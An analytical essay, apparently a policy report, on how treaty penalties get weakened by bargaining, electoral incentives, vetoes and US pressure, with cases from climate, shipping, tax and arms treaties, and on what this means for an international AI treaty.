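### How a penalty can keep out the state it is meant for

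Suppose a treaty is worth 6 a year to a state that keeps the rules, after compliance costs. Breaking them deliberately would save it another 10, but the other members notice and penalise every breach. Even a state that tries to comply sometimes fails, perhaps because of a recession or because a company breaks the rules without the government's knowledge.

| How often the state fails despite trying | Smallest penalty that deters deliberate cheating | Largest penalty at which it will join |
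|---|---|---|
| One year in 20 | 10.5 | 120 |
| One year in five | 12.5 | 30 |
| Two years in five | 16.7 | 15 |

For the state in the last row, a penalty of F makes honest membership worth 6 − 0.4F and cheating worth 16 − F. Honest membership is better than cheating only if F is at least 16.7, but with a penalty that high the state would rather stay out, so no penalty can make it both join and stay honest.

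The members could excuse honest mistakes instead of weakening the penalty. If they could recognise half of the state's failures as honest mistakes and excuse them, the state would move up to the middle row, where a penalty of 20 works. Excusing such mistakes matters for AI because private companies would do most of the regulated training. A government that cannot watch its own developers closely has good reason to fear an automatic penalty, even if it means to comply.

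Governments that support a rule may also want a way out of it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument about trade in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). Political leaders know that they may badly want to protect an industry in a future recession, so they choose penalties high enough to prevent constant breaches but low enough that they could accept the penalty for an occasional one.

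### More members or stricter terms?

Weaker terms can be worth accepting if they bring in enough extra states. Harstad gives a formula for this choice, using the payoffs from the model that stopped at three members. With b and c again set to 1, an effort of x reduces a state's payoff by x²/2.

Suppose ten states are willing to make an effort of 4 each. Each gains 36 from the efforts of the other nine and loses 8 from its own, for a net gain of 28. Some reluctant states would join only if the agreement required an effort of 2. If n of them join and every member makes an effort of 2, each of the original ten gains 2 × (9 + n) and loses 2, for a net gain of 16 + 2n. This exceeds 28 only if n is more than six, so at least seven reluctant states must join for the original ten to be better off.

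Terms that suit the willing states may not help with the problem. With seven extra members, total effort falls from 40 to 34, and the original ten come out ahead only because they are doing less. It takes ten extra members to bring the total back to 40. Harstad points out that a better design might require 4 from the willing states and 2 from the others. With seven reluctant members, each willing state would then get 42, although it would have to accept that others were doing half as much.

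Modest terms can also make a coalition more stable, as Harstad shows, building on work by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus. In the three-state model, members give one another's interests full weight when they set their efforts. Under modest terms, they give those interests only a fraction of that weight.

| Weight on other members' interests | Largest stable coalition | Effort by each member | Payoff to each member |
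|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 21 | 2 | 38 |

Each member gives less weight to each partner but has more partners to consider, so its effort stays the same. This holds only if there are more states worth recruiting. If just five states matter, a weight of 1/10 reduces each one's effort to 0.4 without bringing in any new members. Frontier AI is closer to this case, since so few states can build it.

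Both calculations also add up the members' efforts, which makes no sense for a weakest-link problem, where one unrestrained state can defeat the purpose. Bringing that state in at a limit of 2 helps only if that limit is strict enough to prevent the danger, and recruiting seven countries with no frontier developers doesn't help at all. Negotiators who drop a penalty to win over an indispensable member should therefore ask whether that member will still restrain itself without the penalty, since its signature alone does little to prevent the danger.

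### What negotiators give away

Deleting a penalty is the most obvious concession, but there are several others:

- Negotiators can remove the penalty. According to Downs and colleagues, a plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus because it had no enforcement mechanism and no meaningful restrictions on dumping. Pollution then increased.
- They can let members opt out of particular rules. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, describe treaties whose members adopt technical regulations by vote, often with a right for each state to reject them.
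- They can exempt some states or give them easier targets. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set no emission targets for developing countries, and it allowed Australia to increase its emissions by 8%.
- They can delay the hard part. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required cooperation on research but no cuts in any chemical.
- They can require consensus before a penalty applies. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization, a state that lost a case could veto the ruling.
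- They can replace common obligations with voluntary pledges, as in the Paris Agreement.

Delay is sometimes a good concession, because members can start with easy terms and tighten them later. In 1987, two years after the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol required states to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, by 2000. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by that date. The five years from the 1985 convention to this agreement were quick for an environmental treaty, but AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

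Negotiators can also keep a treaty verifiable by narrowing what it covers. The United States and the Soviet Union spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the main obstacle was on-site inspection. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This narrower ban still allowed underground tests, but it was largely self-enforcing. As Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, each side could easily detect atmospheric tests without sending inspectors and could resume its own in response.

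### Hard bargaining over terms that will last

According to Fearon, states must agree on terms before anyone can enforce them, and strong enforcement makes them bargain harder because they expect the terms to last.

Suppose each of two states would gain 6 a year from a treaty on its own terms and 5 on the other's. For every year of delay, a state loses the 5 it could have had by giving in. If the treaty will last three years, a state's own terms are worth only 3 more in total, so holding out for even one year is a mistake. If it will last 30 years, they are worth 30 more, and a state could hold out for nearly six years and still come out ahead. Each state may then wait for the other to concede. Weaker enforcement makes the terms matter less, which can make them easier to agree on.

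Trade negotiations partly fit this theory. In the round that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, which led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. But that round still ended with much stronger enforcement than before, so the theory explains stalemates better than it explains weak treaties.

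Some evidence also goes against this view. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions fail mainly because states and companies stop applying them, rather than because governments cannot agree on terms. Fearon accepts that completed negotiations are a biased sample. Governments that think a deal would be unenforceable may never bargain seriously, so researchers have few failures of that kind to study.

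Fearon's account of exclusion is probably the part of his argument most useful for AI. A state that holds out normally risks being left behind, as Britain did when it resisted terms for the European single market and France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area. Such a threat has little force against a state the agreement needs. An AI treaty would be meant to last and would need both the United States and China, so either could hold out for a long time and demand weaker penalties in return for agreeing.

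### Weak treaties can help win elections

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) argues that governments seeking re-election may prefer treaties that their successors might break. In the paper's model, a government negotiates an environmental treaty before an election, and the winner decides whether to comply or pay the penalty. One party is greener than the typical voter, and the other, the brown party, is less green.

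Suppose the green party puts the cost of complying at 4, the typical voter at 6 and the brown party at 8. The penalty then determines whether the election affects compliance.

| Penalty | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Whom the treaty helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Complies | Complies | Neither |
| 7 | Complies | Pays | The green party, because the voter would rather comply |
| 5 | Complies | Pays | The brown party, because the voter would rather pay |
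| 3 | Pays | Pays | Neither |

A green government gains votes from a penalty of 7 and a brown one from a penalty of 5. Neither gains votes from a penalty of 9, the only one in the table that guarantees compliance. The model also predicts over-ambitious targets, because a government that expects its successor to do only part of what the treaty requires has a reason to promise more.

An earlier version of the paper, Battaglini and Harstad (2016), tests the theory on environmental treaties. Across 151 countries and 31 agreements, democracies were more likely to sign within five years of a treaty opening for signature. That fits the theory, but it could equally mean that their voters care more about the environment.

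Evidence from 143 countries and seven air pollution treaties is mixed on whether democracies sign weaker treaties. In simple comparisons between countries, signing a treaty was associated with larger cuts in carbon dioxide in democracies, which contradicts the theory, but the result reversed after accounting for lasting differences between countries. Carbon dioxide is also a questionable measure, because the best-known of these treaties limit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

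Individual cases fit the electoral explanation better. American negotiators at Kyoto aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore took charge and accepted a 7% cut. Gore was planning to run for president in 2000, and the Senate was very unlikely to approve the target. George W. Bush won the election and abandoned plans to ratify. But elections cannot be the whole explanation, because China, which has no competitive national elections, joined India and the United States in refusing compulsory nuclear safety standards after Fukushima.

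### When every member has a veto

A simpler explanation is that treaty negotiations usually run by consensus, so the state that most dislikes a penalty can block it. Chayes and Chayes note the common complaint that treaties settle on the lowest common denominator. They are more sympathetic to this than most critics, because a treaty meant to include everyone has to allow for states with little money or expertise.

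Trade is a good test because the decision rule changed while the subject stayed the same. Under GATT, any member could veto a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues think that without this change, states would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments made at the same time.

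However, states also adopted the tougher rule by consensus, partly because the United States had been threatening to retaliate on its own authority, which gave other governments a reason to prefer a common system. A veto lets a reluctant state block enforcement but doesn't explain why it is reluctant, and a powerful state that wants enforcement can sometimes overcome the others' objections. An AI treaty could let a majority decide on penalties, but the United States or China could still leave if it lost the vote.

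### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set binding emissions targets for 37 mostly rich countries. The targets required an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to Manguiat (2020), in *Compliance mechanisms in Kyoto*. Expert teams reviewed each country's reports and could refer problems to a compliance committee, which had one branch to help countries and another to enforce the targets.

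A country that emitted more than its allowance would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. If its allowance was 100 and it emitted 110, it would lose 13. The enforcement branch could also demand a plan for returning to compliance.

This penalty was substantial on paper, but a country could escape it in several ways. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations' climate science panel, cites the objection that a country could postpone the repayment indefinitely. It could also bargain for a looser target in the next period. In the example above, an allowance of 113 would cancel the whole penalty. If the country accepted no further target, there would be no allowance to deduct the penalty from.

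The penalty's legal force was also doubtful. Under Article 18 of the protocol, consequences could be binding only if members adopted them as an amendment. A 2000 negotiating text under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) included that option, but members adopted the procedures by an ordinary decision, which is cited in the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022).

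The penalty did not make Canada meet its target. A Liberal government had promised to cut emissions by 6%, but the Conservative government that took office in 2006 did little to meet that target. By 2011, Battaglini and Harstad report, emissions were more than 30% above it. An excess of 30% would have cut Canada's next emissions allowance by 39%. Canada gave notice of withdrawal that year and never took on a second target. The penalty may have given Canada another reason to leave, but the country had ignored its target for years before any penalty was due.

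Other countries stayed in the protocol but refused new binding targets. Japan met its first target only by buying emission credits from abroad, then chose voluntary goals. New Zealand also declined a second binding target. The countries that accepted new targets agreed to an average cut of 18% by 2020.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped common enforcement. Each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and faces no penalty for missing it. In return, the agreement attracted 195 signatories. Harstad argues that the change was reasonable because, by the 2010s, emerging economies had become too important to leave out, and fewer rich countries were willing to accept binding targets whatever the others did. In the model, both developments favour broad agreements over deep ones. But Harstad also says that two climate agreements are very few observations for testing a theory.

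The weaker terms did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement either. It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although it faced no penalty for missing its pledge. Removing penalties can persuade a state that fears punishment for failure, but it does little to satisfy a government that objects to the agreement's purpose.

### Disabling enforcement from the inside

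The United States weakened the WTO's enforcement without leaving. Its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, needs three members to decide a case, and appointments require consensus. American governments of both parties complained that the body had exceeded its powers, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear new appeals, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

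A state that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a body that cannot meet, which stops the ruling from taking effect. In practice, the losing side has regained much of the veto it had under GATT. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeals system in 2020, but it covers only the states that join, and the United States has not joined.

Strict organisations lose no more members than lenient ones, perhaps partly because a powerful state that dislikes a penalty may find it easier to disable the penalty than to leave. The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but kept the veto over appointments. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if a single member could block the appointment of inspectors or the budget for inspections.

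### Does losing the penalty matter?

The answer depends on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally try to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, but find it plausible because states rarely sign treaties that conflict with their interests, officials save effort by following established rules, and governments feel some obligation to keep their word. On this view, most breaches result from unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy.

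Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures, which a fine would not have given them. The members set up a group of experts to find out what help these countries needed.

But some breaches don't fit this description. Some members of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution missed their targets even though the text was clear and they had enough time, and more capable governments were no better at complying.

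Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high, but they think this is because most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are a waste of money because, of two districts' orchestras, the one that rehearses less makes no more mistakes. She overlooks that this orchestra may have switched to easier music. States similarly tend to avoid agreements they would be tempted to break, so a good compliance record is weak evidence of how they would behave under stricter terms.

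In their model of a trade agreement, the punishment needed to enforce tariff cuts grows quickly as the cuts deepen. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to hold them to a 5% reduction, but a reduction of about 37% requires the threat of permanent punishment, and no threat can sustain a deeper cut.

Both sides of the debate can cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which made the ships more expensive and reduced the cargo they could hold. Compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could now see a breach by looking at the ship, which supports those who put transparency first. But ports could also detain a ship that broke the rules,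 which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Because easier detection and the threat of detention came together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Fearon thinks Downs and colleagues overstate the importance of enforcement. If enforcement were the main obstacle to deeper agreements, leaders would regret what they were missing and look for better ways to enforce a deal. In the 1950s, senior American officials instead believed their country could outlast the Soviet Union in an arms race and get better terms later, so stronger penalties would not have changed their minds.

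An AI treaty would have to deal with both kinds of breach. A government might not know that a company had exceeded the training limit, just as American and West German export controls failed to stop suppliers in both countries from helping Iraq's nuclear programme. Clear definitions and technical help would make such failures rarer, but they would not deter a government that was secretly trying to win a race for advanced AI. Such a government has far more to gain than a shipowner who dumps oil. Members of an AI treaty might comply perfectly with a loose cap for several years and still learn very little about whether a strict one would hold.

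## What did US pressure do to the shipping and tax agreements?

The United States recently attacked the enforcement provisions of two agreements that most members still supported. The first would charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments have twice put off adopting it and have reopened its main terms. The second sets a minimum corporate tax rate. It survives, but other countries can no longer use its enforcement rules against American companies.

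### How the shipping charge would work

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. In 2023 they set a target of net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework is their plan for getting there. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, explain that it covers the large ships that produce 85% of the industry's emissions. It has three main parts:

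- A fuel standard limits the greenhouse gases a ship may cause per unit of energy, counting everything from making the fuel to burning it. There are two limits, one stricter than the other, and both tighten every year.
- A ship that misses the stricter limit pays a charge on its excess emissions, and a higher rate on any that also exceed the looser limit. American Action Forum's *A Global Carbon Tax on Shipping Emissions* gives the rates as $100 and $380 a tonne.
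- The money goes into an IMO fund, which rewards the cleanest ships and helps poorer countries with the cost of the transition.

Suppose a ship emits 10,000 tonnes in a year, against a stricter limit of 8,000 and a looser limit of 9,000. The charge is $100 a tonne on the first 1,000 tonnes above the stricter limit and $380 a tonne on the next 1,000, or $480,000 in all. Ships that emit less than the stricter limit earn credits, which ships above the looser limit can buy to cover part of the higher charge.

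The rate matters because clean fuel is expensive. In October 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), conventional fuel in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule and sustainable methanol $48.47. A gigajoule of conventional fuel causes roughly 0.093 tonnes of emissions, so an owner who switched would pay about $280 for each tonne avoided, even if the methanol caused no emissions. Switching is therefore worthwhile at a charge of $380 a tonne but not at $100.

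### From a majority for the charge to a majority for delay

In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the framework. Members approved it anyway, by 63 votes to 16. India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed* lists the European Union's members, China, India, Japan, Brazil and Britain among the supporters, and describes the 16 opponents as oil producers. The vote approved only the draft, which members still had to adopt at a special session in October.

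The threats became more specific as that session approached. In August four members of President Trump's cabinet, including Rubio and Lutnick, warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework passed. Their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* called the framework a global carbon tax that would benefit China and shut out American liquefied natural gas. By October the possible penalties included sanctions, visa restrictions, port fees and limits on access to American ports, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

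The October session voted to adjourn for a year instead of voting on the framework. Saudi Arabia proposed the motion, which passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that, among the countries that had supported the framework in April, China and India voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. Greece and Cyprus broke an agreed EU position by abstaining, as Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain* reports. Argentina, which had abstained in April, now opposed the framework.

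If those six former supporters had all voted against the delay, the vote would have tied 55 to 55 and the motion would have fallen short of a majority. Turnout also mattered, rising from 103 delegations in April to 127 in October.

Adjourning also let a government under pressure help stop the framework without voting against a text it had approved six months earlier. Saudi Arabia presented the motion as a chance to "choose unity", according to Riviera Maritime Media's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Brazil's delegation argued that adjourning amounted to saying no, Lloyd's List reported.

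At the IMO, states that together hold more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year* explains. This gives Liberia and Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships, far more power than their single votes suggest. Large flag states like these are closer to indispensable to a shipping agreement than the United States is.

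The United States has few ships of its own to withhold from a shipping agreement, but it can punish other countries' ships. In December 2026 the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission described warning major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal, according to The Standard's *US warns major shipping nations over carbon tax proposal, FT reports*.

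### Members still liked the design

The National Law Review (2026) reports that the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework in March 2026. Members kept it at the environment committee's spring meeting but agreed that they could propose changes. Both sides called this a success. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a broad coalition had resisted US pressure. *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax* (Pigott, 2026), a State Department statement, credited American diplomats with forcing the IMO to negotiate on alternatives without the charge. Later events have mostly supported Pigott's account.

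Two working groups followed, in September and November. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that observers at the September meeting thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money. Delegates firmly rejected a Japanese proposal to let shipowners direct their own contributions.

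In November, researchers at University College London found that most states that spoke still preferred the original central fund, cash rewards and two limits. But Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that support had risen for paying directly into projects instead of a fund, an idea close to the one delegates had rejected in September.

These counts are rough. The November one covers only the states that chose to speak, and in May Schuler had put the two camps at about the same size. If the counts are even roughly right, though, the United States made governments less willing to vote for the charge without persuading many of them that it was a bad idea.

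Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026) reports that the American delegation also told the November meeting what it could accept. It wanted one limit instead of two, with a review by 2035, and ruled out a carbon tax in any form, any mechanism that passed costs to consumers, and a fund run by the IMO. The delegation said the penalties of October 2025 remained available but that it did not want to use them.

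### What the December 2026 text changed

The committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not reconvene the special session to adopt the framework. On the last day it approved an outline for a new legal text instead. The table compares the framework with the outline, using Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) and *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο* from newmoney, a Greek business site.

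| Clause | Framework of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel standard | Two limits, with targets for 2028 to 2035 | One limit that later splits into two; levels and date of the split still open |
| Pace | Both limits tighten every year | Slower at first and faster later, with a review by 2035 |
| Charge | $100 and $380 a tonne | Rate and form still open |
| Other ways to comply | Credits from cleaner ships | Credits, and possibly investment in projects that cut emissions |
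| Fund | IMO fund for clean ships and poorer countries | Still open |
| Rewards for the cleanest fuels | Payments from the fund | Payments, or extra weight when calculating compliance |
| Start | In force in 2027, charges from 2028 | In force in 2029, first compliance period from 2030 |

Delegates have reopened the charge's rate, where the money goes and whether ships would have to pay at all, though they have not deleted the charge itself. *ΙΜΟ* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on Lloyd's List, reports that the working group's chair proposed a compromise under which the penalties could be replaced by voluntary payments or investments, or dropped entirely.

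The investment option, which builds on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would change the charge most. Under the framework, the owner of the ship that owed $480,000 loses that money. If the owner could instead invest that sum in a fuel plant that returned 5% a year, it would keep the asset and collect $24,000 annually, so exceeding the limit would cost it little. Carbon Brief warns that firms could profit from missing their targets. A delegate close to the talks told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how the option would work, and expected small island states to be the last to benefit.

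A low charge would also hurt the owners of clean ships. No shipowner will pay more for a credit than the contribution would cost, as newmoney points out, so the contribution caps what clean ships can earn by selling credits.

The outline already gives the United States its 2035 review and, at least for the first years, its single limit. In return, the American delegation has promised only to review an acceptable draft quickly. Members hope to agree on the legal text in April 2027. IMO rules then require them to circulate it for six months, so they could adopt it in October at the earliest. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, writes that the original framework is technically still under consideration, but its adoption looks increasingly unlikely.

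### How much of this was American pressure?

Oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the charge and would probably have done so without American help. Saudi Arabia moved the adjournment in 2025 and proposed an investment mechanism in 2026. At the spring meeting that year, a group including Russia, Iraq, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates objected that the framework's timetable ignored the cost and availability of fuel.

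That objection has some merit. Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1% of the marine fuel mix, while the IMO's target is at least 5% by 2030. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net Zero Framework* also questions whether the fund could compensate for the burden on smaller carriers and vulnerable states.

Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, blamed changes of government, shifting priorities and unexpected conflicts during the talks, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). Wars and disrupted energy supplies have made many governments more concerned about energy security. That concern doesn't clearly favour either side, since a crisis in oil shipments is also a reason to want ships that need less oil.

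The timing suggests that American pressure still made a large difference in 2025. Clean fuel was already scarce in April, when 63 states voted for the framework. The oil producers had only 16 votes against it then, but 57 states voted for delay in October. Between the two votes, the United States turned a general warning into a list of penalties. But we can't tell from this why a particular government switched. Greece and Cyprus, for example, have large shipowning industries, so they had reason to worry about the charge as well as American port fees.

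### Was the delay worth it?

Dominguez argues that a forced decision would have made later work harder. Members must still cooperate to write the guidelines and set up verification and certification. A framework that the big flag states rejected might also never have taken effect. Lightbourn (2025), in *Unpacking The Shipping Global Carbon Tax Delay*, thought the first delay could lead to a more resilient system. Tristan Smith of University College London, in IMarEST's comments on the December meeting, saw a sign that the more ambitious negotiators still thought a stronger deal was within reach and worth waiting for.

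Critics, however, say the framework was already a compromise and then became the starting point for more concessions. The Pacific islands accepted it after originally seeking a flat levy on all shipping emissions. Tonga complained that the new outline only put off the main fights until the next session. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries could trade away the ambition of a deal they had already reached.

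The delay matters because large ships last about 25 years, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), so a ship delivered in 2028 could still be burning oil in 2053, after the net-zero date. Even the shipowners' main trade body was disappointed, because its members want to know the rules before they order new ships.

If the final text keeps a compulsory charge and the flag states accept it, the delay of two or three years will have been worthwhile. So far, though, the members who wanted the charge have given up a lot and received only further talks.

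### The minimum tax and its American exemption

The dispute over the global minimum tax did end in a deal. More than 130 countries and jurisdictions backed the tax in 2021, in talks under the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and is meant to make them pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

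Suppose a group earns 100 in a tax haven that takes only 5. Leaving aside an allowance for local staff and property, 10 is missing. Countries can collect it in this order:

1. The haven can take the 10 itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its parent company can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the 10, according to how many of its employees and how much of its physical property they have. This is the undertaxed profits rule.

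The third step deters free riding without needing the free rider's consent. A haven has little reason to leave the 10 uncollected, because another country will collect it. A government can't protect its companies by staying out of the agreement. The rule also covered profits in the parent company's own country, so if tax credits cut an American company's rate at home to 12%, other countries could have collected the remaining 3%.

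The Biden administration supported the 2021 deal, but Congress never put it into American law. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared it had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare possible responses to foreign taxes on American companies. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill containing Section 899, a retaliatory tax on investors and companies from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule or certain other taxes. Section 899 would have raised these investors' and companies' American tax rates by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points. In June the other G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress removed Section 899 at the Treasury's request.

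The detailed terms came in the "side-by-side" package that the OECD published on 5 January 2026, after the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the talks had agreed to it:

- For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, groups with an American parent can opt out of the second and third steps.
- The first step still applies to them, so any country can charge its domestic top-up tax on the profits they earn there.
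- Other countries can qualify for the same treatment if they have a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax at home and a broad tax on their companies' foreign income. Only the United States qualified when the package came out.
- Members will complete a review of how the arrangement is working by 2029.

This concession had other causes besides American pressure. The United States had taxed its companies' foreign income under its own minimum tax since 2017, and governments had already promised in the 2021 agreement to consider how the two systems could coexist. The exemption also took away less than it seems to, because a temporary measure had so far kept the undertaxed profits rule from applying to the home profits of groups from countries with a tax rate of at least 20%, including the United States. Supporters can also fairly say that governments avoided a tax war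 and kept the domestic top-up taxes.

The main argument against the exemption is that it gives havens less reason to collect the top-up tax. The American system averages a company's foreign income across countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low ones in a haven. If the haven in the example dropped its top-up tax, a French group would owe the 10 to France, while an American group might keep some or all of it. The haven could then compete for American business again, and other countries' companies would have reason to complain that they faced stricter rules than their American rivals.

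### What each concession bought

| | Shipping | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the United States threatened | States that backed the framework, and their ships | Investors and companies from countries with the undertaxed profits rule |
| With what | Sanctions, visa restrictions and port fees | Higher American taxes |
| What the others conceded | Two delays, a gentler start and a charge open to renegotiation | An exemption from two of the three collection steps |
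| Who benefits from the concession | Potentially every ship above the limits | Groups with an American parent |
| What they got in return | More talks, with the threats still in place | Congress dropped the retaliatory tax, and the rest of the system survived |

The tax negotiators got more for their concession because they were bargaining over a specific bill that Congress could drop, and they could limit the exemption to one country's companies. At the IMO, the United States objects to any global charge, including one that other countries' ships would pay, so exempting American ships would not have met its demands.

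In both cases, as with the WTO's Appellate Body, the United States weakened enforcement without leaving, this time by making other states worse off if they used the provision. An AI treaty that relied on members to penalise American or Chinese developers would be open to the same tactic. Exempting American companies, as the tax agreement did, would not help much. A minimum tax still raises money from everyone else when American groups are exempt, but a limit on frontier AI that exempted American developers would leave out most of the systems it was meant to restrain.

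## How have arms treaties lost their members?

Arms treaties are more like a limit on AI than shipping or tax rules are, because a member that keeps to the limits may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The table gives the exit terms of five arms treaties and the dates when members left or tried to leave.

| Treaty | Terms for leaving | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, with no reason required; the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936 | Japan, 29 December 1934 | Ended for all five members on 31 December 1936 |
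| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice and a statement of "extraordinary events" | North Korea, 12 March 1993 and 10 January 2003 | Suspended a day early in 1993; disputed since 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice and the same kind of statement | United States, 13 December 2001 | Ended on 13 June 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Three months' notice and the same kind of statement | None; Russia announced a suspension on 21 February 2023 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
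| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Six months' notice and a full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict | Five states, 27 June to 20 August 2025 | The five left between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026 |

### Japan and the battleship ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Finke considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had developed yet.

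Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower limit. At talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded the same maximum for every navy, and Britain and the United States refused. Japan then gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest date allowed. Under Article XXIII, one member's notice ended the treaty for all of them.

The same article required the five to hold a conference within a year of the notice. Japan walked out of it in January 1936, after the others had again rejected equal limits. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March. It limited the size of each ship but no longer the size of each fleet, and it let them build bigger ships if a country outside the treaty did. By 1938 Japan had started building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. That year, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the three raised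 their maximum for a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

Two years' notice was a useful warning when a battleship took three or four years to build. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended.

### "Extraordinary events" in practice

The three nuclear treaties in the table let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state has to describe these events, but no court or committee can reject its reasons.

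In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect two suspected nuclear sites. The UN Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and the United States opened talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

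That deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again, this time blaming American hostility and a resolution by the agency. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, which cut the other members' warning from three months to a day. The agency referred the case to the Security Council, which did not penalise the withdrawal. The council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

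The United States followed the exit clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more closely. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that if one side could block a retaliatory strike, the other would build more missiles to get through. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. The United States then waited the full six months before withdrawing.

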